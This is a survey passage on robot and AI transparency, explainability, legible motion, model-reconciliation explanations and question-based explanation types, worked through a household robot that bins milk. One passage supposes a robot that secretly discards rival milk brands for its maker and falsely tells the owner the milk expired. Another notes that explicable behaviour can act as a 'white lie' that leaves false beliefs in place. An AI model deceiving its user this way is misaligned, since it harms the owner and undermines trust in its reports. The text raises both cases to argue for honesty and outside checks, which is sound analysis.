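*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft technical standard on transparency, which the engineering association IEEE (2022) later published as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a *stakeholder*. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and meaningful to the stakeholder in its form and level of detail. It defines *explainability* as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

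The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, starting from 0 for no transparency. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene before and during an accident |
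| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The reasons for those decisions added to the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

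The levels are cumulative for investigators but not for users, so a manufacturer could give users a simulation instead of a printed manual. Under the draft, not every robot is expected to reach the top level. In one example, a fictional company planning a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals aims for level 2 for users, level 3 for accident investigators and level 4 for lawyers. The company leaves out the "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds.

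The definition is stricter than the tests, because it requires information that is meaningful to the stakeholder, while an assessor only checks whether the robot has a given feature. A robot that answered "why did you just do that?" with a sentence about posterior distributions would seem to reach level 3 for users, even if none of them understood it. Level 3 is also worded to cover only the robot's previous action. If an owner came home hours after the robot threw away the milk, the robot might explain why it had returned to its charger but not why it threw away the milk.

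Compliance alone means very little, because a robot needs only level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues expect practically every robot to come with a manual. They accept that "compliant" would be misleading on its own and want manufacturers to report the level for each group. Reporting by group is probably the standard's most useful feature, because a robot may be well documented for engineers but confusing to the person who lives with it.

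Transparency has a broader meaning still in the European Union's AI Act. According to the recital that *Transparency Obligations* quotes, it covers traceability, explainability and making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, including disclosure duties under Article 50, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, dates the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

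### What roboticists call it

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) examines how researchers use these words for robots and virtual characters that interact with people. The search returned 263 papers from the preceding ten years. The two lead authors independently judged their relevance, discussed disagreements, and kept 32.

"Transparency" was the most common term, appearing in twelve titles, and "explainability" appeared in nine, including two that used both. A few titles referred to expressivity, understandability, predictability or communicability, and five used none of these terms. The search partly determined this result because it returned only papers that contained some form of "transparent", "interpretable" or "explainable", so a paper that used only the term "intelligibility" could not have appeared.

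Researchers often used the same word to mean different things. Some adopted Chen and colleagues' definition of transparency. In work on robots that learn from a human teacher, transparency meant showing the teacher what the robot did not yet know. Others treated explanation as a way to correct a person's model of the robot. Planning researchers also speak of transparent plans. Wallkötter and colleagues found that the choice of definition often depended on the experiment's purpose, such as improving teaching, trust, teamwork or ethical decisions.

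Despite this variety, Wallkötter and colleagues identified three features that all the definitions share:

- They describe a capability of the agent or a module within it.
- They specify that the agent should reveal its internal workings, such as its intent, policy or plan.
- They treat a human being as the recipient.

One proposed definition calls an embodied social agent explainable if it can use social cues to provide information about its inner workings, so that an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. These cues may be words, gestures or the direction of the robot's gaze.

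The three shared features are not enough to show that researchers agree on what transparency is. A robot that printed its entire memory for its owner would have all three, and researchers would still argue about whether it was transparent. Wallkötter and colleagues take a position in their own definition by adding the condition that the observer must be *able to infer* something from the cues.

### The scheme from Delft

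Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, try to clear up the confusion by separating what a system does from what its user understands. Two of their four terms describe what the system does. *Transparency* means disclosing relevant elements, such as the system's goals, beliefs and decisions, or facts about its design, such as its intended users. *Explainability* means clarifying those elements by giving their causes and how they relate to each other.

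The other two terms describe the result for the user. *Interpretability* is the extent to which users can draw their own conclusions from what the system has disclosed. *Understandability* is the extent to which they know both the elements and the connections between them. This takes users less effort because the system has supplied the connections.

The scheme sorts systems into three types. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate them with a robot that helps a human partner to find earthquake victims:

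- If the robot decides to search the kitchen but discloses nothing, it is *incomprehensible* to the partner.
- If it says that they should search the kitchen, it is *interpretable*. The partner can guess that it has detected something urgent.
- If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it is *understandable*.

Guesses based on disclosure alone can be wrong. If the robot reveals only that it intends to save all the children first, its partner may conclude that there are many children in the area, when the robot is actually following a norm that gives priority to children because they are the most vulnerable.

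Verhagen and colleagues think Rosenfeld and Richardson have reversed their terms. Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as the user's ability to understand, which is understandability in the Delft scheme. They define interpretability as providing a representation of the algorithm, which is explainability in the Delft scheme. The scheme also conflicts with that of Chen and colleagues, who call a robot that reveals its reasoning transparent at level 2. In the Delft scheme, a robot that uses its reasoning to clarify a decision goes beyond transparency to explainability.

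Designers can use the scheme to plan experiments, varying how much a robot discloses and clarifies and then measuring what users know. Verhagen and colleagues predict that clarification will help people understand the system more fully than disclosure alone, and that teams will work better as a result.

In simple cases, however, disclosing differs little from clarifying. A robot that says "I am binning the milk. The date on the carton has passed" discloses two facts without connecting them, but most owners would infer that the second is the reason for the first. The distinction matters more when the connection is hard to guess, as it was with the children.

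### An open robot and a sealed one

Suppose a manufacturer publishes all the source code of its household robot, but the owner can't read code. The robot is transparent if the word means open to inspection. It is not intelligible in Bellotti and Edwards's sense, which requires it to represent what it knows *to its users*. Chen and colleagues would not call it transparent, since the code does not help the owner understand anything. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, the code is perfectly faithful but not explicit to the owner, so the robot may be transparent to a programmer but not to her. Under IEEE 7001, the answer would also depend on the audience, because the code might help to satisfy a safety certifier but would do nothing for the user.

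The published code is a bigger problem for the Delft scheme. Verhagen and colleagues call transparency objective, meaning that disclosing information does not depend on the user's state of mind. By that standard, the manufacturer has disclosed everything. But Verhagen and colleagues also claim that transparency makes an incomprehensible system interpretable, and the owner can't interpret this one. They could reply that their definition requires disclosure that *enables* users to analyse and exploit the information. This would make the claim true, but whether disclosure enables the owner to do so depends on what she knows, so transparency would no longer be independent of the user.

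Even a programmer might not learn much from the code. If a neural network misread the date, the code would show how the network calculates but not why these pixels produced that date. Winfield and colleagues report that the group drafting the standard faced the same question of whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves. Publishing the code still helps the owner somewhat, because other people can examine it for her. A consumer organisation could look for a hidden rule, for instance.

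Now suppose that nobody outside the company can examine a second robot's program or logs, but the robot answers every question clearly and its owner finds the answers helpful. This robot does well under Chen and colleagues' definition, and it appears understandable in the Delft scheme. Under IEEE 7001, it could reach level 3 or 4 for users but level 0 for accident investigators.

The owner has no way to check the robot's answers against its internal workings. For example, a robot whose manufacturer has a deal with a dairy could throw away rival brands of milk and, when the owner asks why, reply that it believed the milk had expired. This answer is clear and relevant but false. It fails the standard's requirement of honesty and Rosenfeld and Richardson's requirement of faithfulness, but the owner can't tell that from the answer alone.

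Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, criticise the European Union's original proposal for the AI Act. When a system's provider supplies the explanations, it controls what outsiders see, and nobody independent checks whether the explanations are accurate. Busuioc et al. argue that such explanations have replaced transparency and make manipulation possible.

This objection is strong, but outsiders can still learn something from experiments. The owner could put two brands with the same date in the fridge and see which one disappears. Such experiments can reveal a simple rule that applies every day, but they are unlikely to reveal one that rarely applies, and the owner can't use them to reconstruct what happened on a particular afternoon.

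It therefore makes sense to use "transparency" for openness to inspection and "intelligibility" for a system's capacity to show users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing. In these terms, the first robot is transparent without being intelligible to its owner, and the reverse holds for the second if its answers are true. The drawback is that much of the research published as work on transparency, including that of Chen and colleagues, is about intelligibility under these definitions.

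The last column of the table shows where each property belongs, though some placements are debatable. For example, Verhagen and colleagues describe all four of their properties as characteristics of the system, but two of them measure what a user knows or can work out.

| Term | Definition | Author | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Capacity to show users what the system knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it | Bellotti and Edwards | System |
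| Transparency | How well an interface helps an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning | Chen and colleagues | System (its interface) |
| Transparency | An interpretation that is both faithful to the algorithm and explicit to the user | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Message, for a given person |
| Explainability | The user's ability to understand the agent's logic | Rosenfeld and Richardson | Person |
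| Transparency | Transfer of honest, causally relevant information in a form meaningful to the stakeholder | Draft IEEE 7001, in Winfield and colleagues | Message, for a given person |
| Explainability | How accessible the system's internal state and decision-making are to non-experts | Draft IEEE 7001, in Winfield and colleagues | System, for a given person |
| Explainability | Ability to reveal inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why the agent acts | Wallkötter and colleagues | System |
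| Transparency | Disclosing relevant elements of the system | Verhagen and colleagues | System |
| Explainability | Clarifying disclosed elements by giving causes and relations | Verhagen and colleagues | System |
| Interpretability | How far users can draw their own conclusions from what the system discloses | Verhagen and colleagues | Person |
| Understandability | How far users know the disclosed elements and the connections between them | Verhagen and colleagues | Person |

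## Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

People can also understand a robot by watching it. Suppose the owner is at home and sees the robot set off across the kitchen with a carton of milk. If it heads straight for the fridge, she can tell what it is doing without a message. Researchers distinguish three properties that help observers in this way:

- Behaviour is *legible* if an observer can quickly tell which goal the robot is pursuing.
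- It is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal can tell what the robot will do next.
- It is *explicable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expected.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that legible motion and expected motion can conflict. The longer journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares the difference to handwriting. People take care to write legibly for others, but nobody expects such careful writing in a private diary. If two bottles stand close together, people expect a robot to reach straight for its target, but for most of the way this motion could be heading for either one. A reach that bends away from the wrong bottle looks odd but reveals the target sooner.

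Dragan and Srinivasa call motion "predictable" when it matches what an observer would expect given the goal, which is the definition of "explicable" above. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish the two terms in *Explicability?* (2018). The terms coincide when the observer expects exactly one path, as with a straight reach, but differ when several paths seem equally good. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues also note that some planning researchers call legible plans "transparent", which gives that word another sense.

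### The planning problem and the observer model

All three properties depend on what the observer believes about the robot. To represent those beliefs, researchers describe the robot's task as a planning problem. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write it as

M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩

- F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the carton is in the fridge".
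- A is the set of actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.
- I is the initial state and G is the goal.
- C gives the cost of each action, for example in time or energy.

A plan π is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G. Its cost C(π, M) is the sum of the costs of its actions, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

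The robot plans with its own model, Mᴿ. The *observer model*, Mᴴ, is what an observer believes about the robot's planning problem, and any part of it may be wrong. The observer may not know, for instance, that the floor is wet or that the robot can't drive with its arm stretched out.

Explicability is a matter of how far a plan is from the plans the observer expects. If she expects one of the cheapest plans, we can measure this distance by cost:

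explicability of π = −[C(π, Mᴴ) − C\*(Mᴴ)]

A score of 0 means the plan looks as good as any to her, and lower scores mean it looks wasteful. Sreedharan and colleagues also allow other measures of distance, such as how many actions differ.

Predictability concerns a plan in progress. Let p be the robot's moves so far and N(p, Mᴴ) the number of ways in which the observer thinks it might finish:

predictability of p = 1 / N(p, Mᴴ)

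For legibility, the observer does not know the goal but has several candidates in mind. If g\* is the true goal, then

legibility of p = P(g\* | p)

This is the probability she assigns to the true goal after seeing p. Chakraborti and colleagues use a simpler version that counts the goals consistent with p.

### A kitchen with nine squares

The following map shows a small kitchen. The robot moves one square up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per move, and never returns to a square it has left.

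| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Fridge | | Bin |
| **Centre** | | | |
| **Bottom** | | Robot | |

Suppose the owner knows that the robot is going to the fridge and expects it to take a shortest route. There are three such routes, each three moves long. The table compares them with a five-move detour past the bin.

| Plan | Explicability | Shortest ways to finish after each move |
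|---|---|---|
| Left, up, up | 0 | 1, then 1 |
| Up, left, up | 0 | 2, then 1 |
| Up, up, left | 0 | 2, then 1 |
| Right, up, up, left, left | −2 | 3, then 3, then 1, then 1 |

If the robot starts by going up, its plan is explicable but not yet predictable. The owner isn't surprised, but she can't tell whether it will turn left now or keep going up. The detour is inexplicable because it takes two more moves than necessary. But once the robot reaches the bin, she can predict the rest of its route, because the only shortest path to the fridge is straight along the top row. Chakraborti and colleagues use similar grids to show that neither property implies the other.

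Now suppose she doesn't know whether the robot is taking the milk to the fridge or to the bin. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect efficient movement, so a goal becomes less probable the more effort the robot would have wasted if it were heading there. On a grid, their formula is

P(g | p) = P(g) · exp[−(c + V_g(Q) − V_g(S))] / Z

S is the starting square, Q is the robot's current square and c is the cost of its moves so far. V_g(x) is the lowest cost of getting from square x to goal g, and P(g) is the probability of g before the robot moves. Z is the sum of the numerators for all the goals, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression in round brackets is the wasted effort.

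Say the owner initially thinks that the fridge and the bin are equally likely, and the robot moves left. Both goals were three moves away. The fridge is now two moves away, so the wasted effort is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The bin is now four moves away, so it is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. The probability of the fridge is therefore

1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

If the robot moves up instead, it gets closer to both goals, and the probability that it is heading for the fridge stays at 0.5. If it moves right to begin the detour, that probability falls to 0.12, and she has good reason to think the robot is taking her milk to the bin.

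Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path by averaging this probability over time, giving more weight to the early part because a legible path reveals the goal quickly.

### Can people read legible motion?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their definitions with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects close together. In one version the path was direct, and in the other it bent away from the wrong object. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

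The direct path matched expectations better by an average of 0.8 points. The bent path scored higher on a measure that combined speed with correct guesses, 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both results fit the theory, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

The direct path also failed to match expectations better for HERB, although the formula was based on the assumption that everyone would expect the shortest path. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it reached directly, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

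Exaggerating a motion too much can make its goal less clear. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula can favour ever wider curves, because each one makes the wrong goal look even less likely than the right one. They showed 297 people a dot that followed one of seven paths, from direct to extremely curved. Legibility rose at first as the curve widened, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme curve were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa recommend limiting how inefficient a legible path may be. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to generate reaching motions with a chosen degree of legibility, though so far only in simulation.

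### Adding "something else" to the list of goals

The formula goes wrong with extreme curves because it forces the observer to choose between the listed goals. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, add a model M⁰ of a robot that acts at random. It stands for everything the observer hasn't thought of, including a malfunction. The three properties then become probabilities in a single calculation:

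- The explicability of p is the total probability of all the models except M⁰.
- Its legibility is the total probability of those models, again without M⁰, that have the true goal.
- Its predictability is the probability that the observer assigns to the way the robot will in fact finish.

On this account, inexplicable behaviour can't be legible, because the models that count towards legibility are among those that count towards explicability.

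Suppose a robot takes a long, winding path to fetch coffee, and this path has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the robot wants coffee, 1 in 1,000,000 if it wants the mail, and 1 in 100 if it acts at random (M⁰). If coffee and mail are the only options and equally likely at first, the observer should be 99.9% sure that the robot wants coffee. If she initially gives 45% to each of them and 10% to M⁰, she should end up with 31% for coffee and 69% for M⁰.

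Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with an imaginary office robot. They told participants that it might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something else, and added a plant and a bin to the map. One group saw a roundabout path that made it impossible for the robot to reach the mail, which would be strong evidence for coffee under the older formula. Of 30 people, 27 answered that the robot's goal was neither. Another group saw a path that was also explicable, and 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee. The instructions and the extra objects encouraged people to consider other goals, so the result doesn't refute the older formula for cases where the options are fixed, though few homes or offices are like that.

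### Correcting the observer model

When a robot has a good reason to behave unexpectedly, it can tell the observer what she is missing. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a search for corrections to the observer's model, a process they call *model reconciliation*. It builds on the idea that explanations should be social and contrastive, so the robot starts from what the observer believes, and the corrections have to show that its plan is at least as good as every alternative.

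Suppose three squares of the kitchen floor are wet: the bottom left, the centre left and the centre. The robot has to crawl across wet floor, so entering one of these squares costs 4 instead of 1. The owner knows where the robot is going but thinks that the whole floor is dry. The robot can find an explanation as follows:

1. It finds the cheapest plan in its own model, Mᴿ. This is the detour past the bin, which costs 5. The cheapest of the three direct routes is "up, up, left", which costs 6.
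2. It evaluates the detour in the observer model, Mᴴ. The detour costs 5 there too, but the direct routes cost only 3, so it needs explaining.
3. It lists the differences between the models, which are the three wet squares.
4. It tries each correction alone in a copy of Mᴴ and plans again. None is enough, because at least one dry-looking route with a cost of 3 always remains.
5. It tries pairs. If the owner knows that the centre and the centre left are wet, every direct route costs at least 6 in her model, and the detour is the best plan.

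The robot can stop there and tell her about those two squares. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a *minimally complete explanation*. It is complete if C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂), where M̂ is the observer model after the corrections, and minimal if no smaller set of corrections would achieve this. Every correction must also agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't make its plan look good by inventing a puddle.

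The centre and the bottom left would have worked equally well. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there is often more than one minimal explanation, and that people may value one more than another even when the theory treats them as equivalent. The owner, for example, might prefer to hear about the square she is about to step on.

A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck, drive and put the block down. The user doesn't know that tucking also lowers the torso, or that driving has any preconditions besides being in the right place, so tucking seems pointless to her. The minimal explanation is that the arm must be tucked before the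 robot can drive.

Suppose she later learns that the torso must be lowered as well. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so she will now think the plan can't work. The robot could have prevented this by also telling her what tucking does. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if further corrections can't undo it. Such explanations are safer but often longer.

In a follow-up by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, people took the role of a rescue robot and explained twelve plans to a teammate with a faulty map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that each plan was correct and optimal, and most often they corrected every difference between the maps. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Many participants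 added written notes, which suggests that they didn't consider map corrections sufficient. This part of the study doesn't show whether recipients understand such explanations.

### Explaining, or doing what people expect

Instead of explaining the detour, the robot could take a route that its owner expects. The best of these is "up, up, left". Its options are as follows, where "surprise" is the extra cost that the owner sees in the plan:

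| Option | Cost of plan | Facts to tell | Surprise left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour without explanation | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Detour with explanation | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Up, up, left | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer counts each fact and each unit of surprise as 1, the options have total penalties of 7, 7 and 6, so the robot should do what the owner expects. If the penalty for entering a wet square were 10 instead of 4, the expected route would total 12 and the detour would be better. Whether the robot should explain the detour would depend on how the designer weighed an interruption against a surprise.

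A planner can make this trade-off while choosing its actions, as Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) propose in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*. Its best plan may combine the two approaches. In an example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), a robot takes a route on which it opens a door. The observer can then see that the door is open, so the robot only has to tell her about a blocked corridor.

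Behaving as expected has a drawback that the table leaves out. If the robot crosses the wet floor without comment, its owner will still think the floor is dry and may slip. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explicable behaviour can reinforce false beliefs, and suggest that it could be regarded as a white lie. In this kitchen, correcting the owner's belief would probably be worth even two interruptions.

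### What if the robot misjudges the observer?

These methods need an observer model, and robots rarely have an accurate one. The 2017 paper on model reconciliation assumes that the robot has one, in the same format as its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss weaker assumptions in their book. The robot might know part of the model, learn a substitute from data about people, or assume a typical user. If it is unsure whether the observer knows each of k items, there are 2ᵏ possible observer models. For example, if it doesn't know which of the three wet squares the owner has noticed, there are eight. An explanation that mentions every wet square works for all eight, but it may tell her things she already knows.

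Another approach lets the person direct the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), her question adds a constraint to the planning problem. If she asks why the robot didn't go left first, the robot can replan with that move required and report that the best such route costs 9 instead of 5. The robot doesn't need a model of her beliefs, but she learns only that the other route is worse and has to ask again to find out about the wet floor.

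People are also imperfect planners. A minimally complete explanation works only if the owner can use the new facts to compare the routes. That is easy with nine squares but much harder in a collapsed building with dozens of corridors. One way to allow for this is to assume that people expect behaviour to be only approximately efficient. In the legibility formula, this means multiplying the wasted effort by a number β. With β = 1, the probability of the fridge after a move to the left was 0.88. With β = 0.5 it is 0.73, and with β = 0 it stays at 0.5 because the observer learns nothing from the move. This adjustment makes the observer less certain, but it doesn't represent systematic limits, such as being unable to think more than a few steps ahead. Chakraborti and colleagues found surprisingly little research on such limits.

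Some researchers learn what observers expect by asking many people to rate or label a robot's plans. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that the resulting models will fit individuals, because people can have very different expectations of how a robot should do a task. The five answers about HERB suggest that this is a problem even for a simple reach. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn from each user's demonstrations, or that users could get used to how it moves. In their early results, familiarity helped people anticipate some kinds of motion but had severe limitations, especially when the motion looked unnatural.

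### Legible robots among people

Recent experiments also raise the question of what a robot should make legible, which in most earlier work was its destination. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people repeatedly walked towards a robot in a hallway two metres wide. Each person met five versions of the robot: one signalled its destination, one signalled a randomly chosen passing side, two adapted the side to the person's movements, and one was not designed to be legible.

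For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest point the two had settled on paths with comfortable space between them. The average was 0.08 seconds for the robot that signalled its destination and 0.28 seconds for the one that signalled nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 1.22 seconds with the random side, and 1.16 and 1.63 seconds with the two adaptive versions. This makes sense because people can see that a robot in a corridor is heading for the other end, but they still need to know on which side it will pass.

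Participants rated the adaptive robots as more competent than the others. On average, they rated the robot with the random side the same as the one that signalled nothing, so they may have liked the adaptive robots more for getting out of their way than for being clear. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading, they gave similar answers for all five versions.

Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. These distracted participants did not rate the two adaptive robots any better than the one without signals, but the adaptive robots still settled the encounters earlier, which suggests that legible motion can help people who hardly notice it.

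A robot can also use motion to show its guess about what a person wants. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot arm that guesses which object its user is steering towards and helps them reach it. If the arm's motion reveals its guess, the user can let go of the joystick when the guess is right and correct it early when it is wrong. In experiments with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's guesses better and put less effort into steering than with ordinary assistance.

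Motion seems less clear than words. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Participants answered correctly about 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, 44% when it used body movements such as leaning, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with written text. Body movements left people slightly less confident than no signal did.

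The comparison is biased towards words, because a message such as "TURNING LEFT" is nearly identical to one of the possible answers, and the researchers had not optimised the movements for legibility. Online viewers also don't have to deal with street noise or read a sign from a bad angle. Still, the gap is large enough that a robot should probably not rely on movement alone when a misunderstanding could hurt someone.

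## Types of explanation by the question answered

Legible movement only helps people who are watching, and the owner of the household robot was out when it threw away her milk. She has to ask about it afterwards, and "why?" is only one of the questions she might have. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, distinguished five kinds of question. Theirs is the most used taxonomy of this sort:

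- *What* did the system do?
- *Why* did it do that?
- *Why Not*: why didn't it do something else?
- *What If*: what would it do in different circumstances?
- *How To*: what would get it to do a particular thing?

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes Why Not questions from What If questions, which are easy to confuse because both mention something that did not happen. A Why Not question asks about something the robot did and compares it with an alternative, called the foil, as in "Why did you bin the milk instead of keeping it?" A What If question asks about a hypothetical case, as in "What would you have done if the date had been tomorrow?"

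### Answering the questions from a decision tree

A small decision tree is enough to show how a program can compute each answer. Suppose the robot decides what to do with a carton from three numbers:

- c is its confidence in its reading of the date, from 0 to 1.
- d is the number of days since that date, which is negative if the date is still to come.
- o is the number of days since someone opened the carton.

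It then applies up to three tests:

1. Is c at least 0.90? If not, ask the owner. If so, go to test 2.
2. Is d greater than 0? If so, bin the carton. If not, go to test 3.
3. Is o greater than 7? If so, bin the carton. If not, keep it.

For the owner's milk, c = 0.97, d = 4 and o = 2. The robot's confidence is high enough to pass the first test. The second test shows that the date has passed, so the robot bins the milk without running the third.

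| Question | How to compute the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | Read the outcome at the end of the path | I binned the milk |
| Why? | List the conditions on the path that the robot took | c ≥ 0.90 and d > 0: I was sure of the date, and it had passed |
| Why didn't you keep it? | Take the path to "keep" and list the conditions that this carton fails | It fails d ≤ 0: the date had passed |
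| Why didn't you ask me? | Do the same for the path to "ask" | It fails c < 0.90: I was too sure of the date to ask |
| What if the date had been tomorrow? | Set d to −1 and run the tests again | I would have kept it, since o = 2 |
| How could I get you to keep a carton? | List the conditions on every path to "keep" | c ≥ 0.90, d ≤ 0 and o ≤ 7 |

A Why answer can omit a reason that the Why Not answer includes. If the carton had been open for nine days, the robot would still have binned it at the second test, and the Why answer would still mention only the date. The owner might wrongly conclude that the robot would have kept the milk if the date had been later, when the third test would have binned it anyway. The Why Not answer would include both failed conditions for keeping the carton, d ≤ 0 and o ≤ 7.

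None of these answers shows that the robot misread the date, because the tree starts from d = 4 and contains no information about how the vision system produced that number.

### From five questions to nine

Lim and Dey later built a software package, the Intelligibility Toolkit, that generates answers to eight types of question. It adds three to the original five:

- *Inputs* are the details that affected the result. For the milk, these are c = 0.97, d = 4 and o = 2.
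- *Outputs* are the results the system could have given: keep, bin or ask.
- *Certainty* is how confident the system is in its result. If the robot learned its tree from examples, and 46 of the 50 examples that ended at the same point carried the label "bin", it could report 92%.

The 92% is how often binning is right for cartons with these readings. It is separate from the robot's 0.97 confidence in the date, and it would be just as high if the readings were wrong.

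Lim and Dey (2011), in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, tried out all eight types in Laκsa, an application that tells a person's contacts whether she is available. It infers this from information such as her location, movement, calendar and the sounds around her phone. Lim and Dey added a ninth type, *Description*, which explains what the application's terms mean. For example, they renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness" and explained such features by relating them to ordinary sounds.

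The form of an answer depends on how the system reached its result. If a user asks why Laκsa has placed her at the office, it shows a map on which a circle around her estimated position overlaps a circle around the office. If she asks why it does not classify a sound as talking, it shows a bar chart of the evidence, in which most features favour music and only the changes in pitch favour talking.

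Lim and Dey left out answers that users could not act on. A Laκsa user can ask what her availability would be if her phone were on silent, but not what the application would recognize if the sound had a different entropy, because she has no practical way to change the entropy. Even so, some people who tried Laκsa had trouble with the explanations because they lacked background knowledge.

### Questions the tree cannot answer

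The owner might also ask why anyone should throw out milk after the printed date. The robot's tree doesn't contain the answer, just as MYCIN could cite a rule but not the medical reason behind it. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) include such questions in *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, which lists nine types of explanation. They compiled the list from the literature while designing health assistants, and illustrated each type with a question that a doctor or nurse might ask. The questions below apply these types to the milk.

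| Type | What the explanation draws on | Question about the milk |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Similar earlier cases | When have you done this before? |
| Contextual | The user, the situation and the wider surroundings | What made you clear out the fridge today? |
| Contrastive | A comparison of fact and foil | Why bin the milk rather than keep it? |
| Counterfactual | The result that different inputs would have given | What if the date had been tomorrow? |
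| Everyday | General knowledge of how the world works | Why throw out old milk? |
| Scientific | Observations, measurements and theories | What do bacteria do in milk after a week? |
| Simulation-based | An imitation of a process and its results | What would happen if you left it in the fridge? |
| Statistical | Data on how often something happens | How often is milk off four days after its date? |
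| Trace-based | The steps the system took | How did you get from the photograph to the bin? |

Several of Chari and colleagues' types correspond to Lim and Dey's. Trace-based explanations answer Why questions, contrastive explanations answer Why Not questions, and counterfactual explanations answer What If questions. The everyday and scientific types have no counterpart in Lim and Dey's toolkit because they require knowledge from outside the system. Chari and colleagues acknowledge that the common sense needed for everyday explanations may be difficult to collect and use.

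The catalogue mixes two ways of sorting explanations, so one explanation can belong to several types. "Contrastive" describes the question, whereas "scientific" and "statistical" describe the material in the answer. If the owner asks why the robot binned the milk rather than keeping it, and it replies that most milk is off four days after its date, the answer is both contrastive and statistical. Because of these overlaps, the catalogue works better as a checklist for designers than as a classification. Chari and colleagues accept the overlaps and recommend combining types to suit the user.

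A companion paper, *Explanation Ontology* (2020), specifies conditions that a system must meet to produce each type of explanation. A case-based explanation requires an earlier, similar case that already has an explanation. A contrastive explanation requires a second recommendation that the system made or could have made.

### Which answers help people understand a system?

Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested their types in two studies with 211 participants in total. People saw examples of a system's behaviour, either with automatically generated explanations of one type or with no explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. Explanations of the Why type improved participants' understanding of the system and increased their trust in it. Participants who saw Why Not explanations understood it less well but still performed adequately. What If and How To explanations brought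 little benefit.

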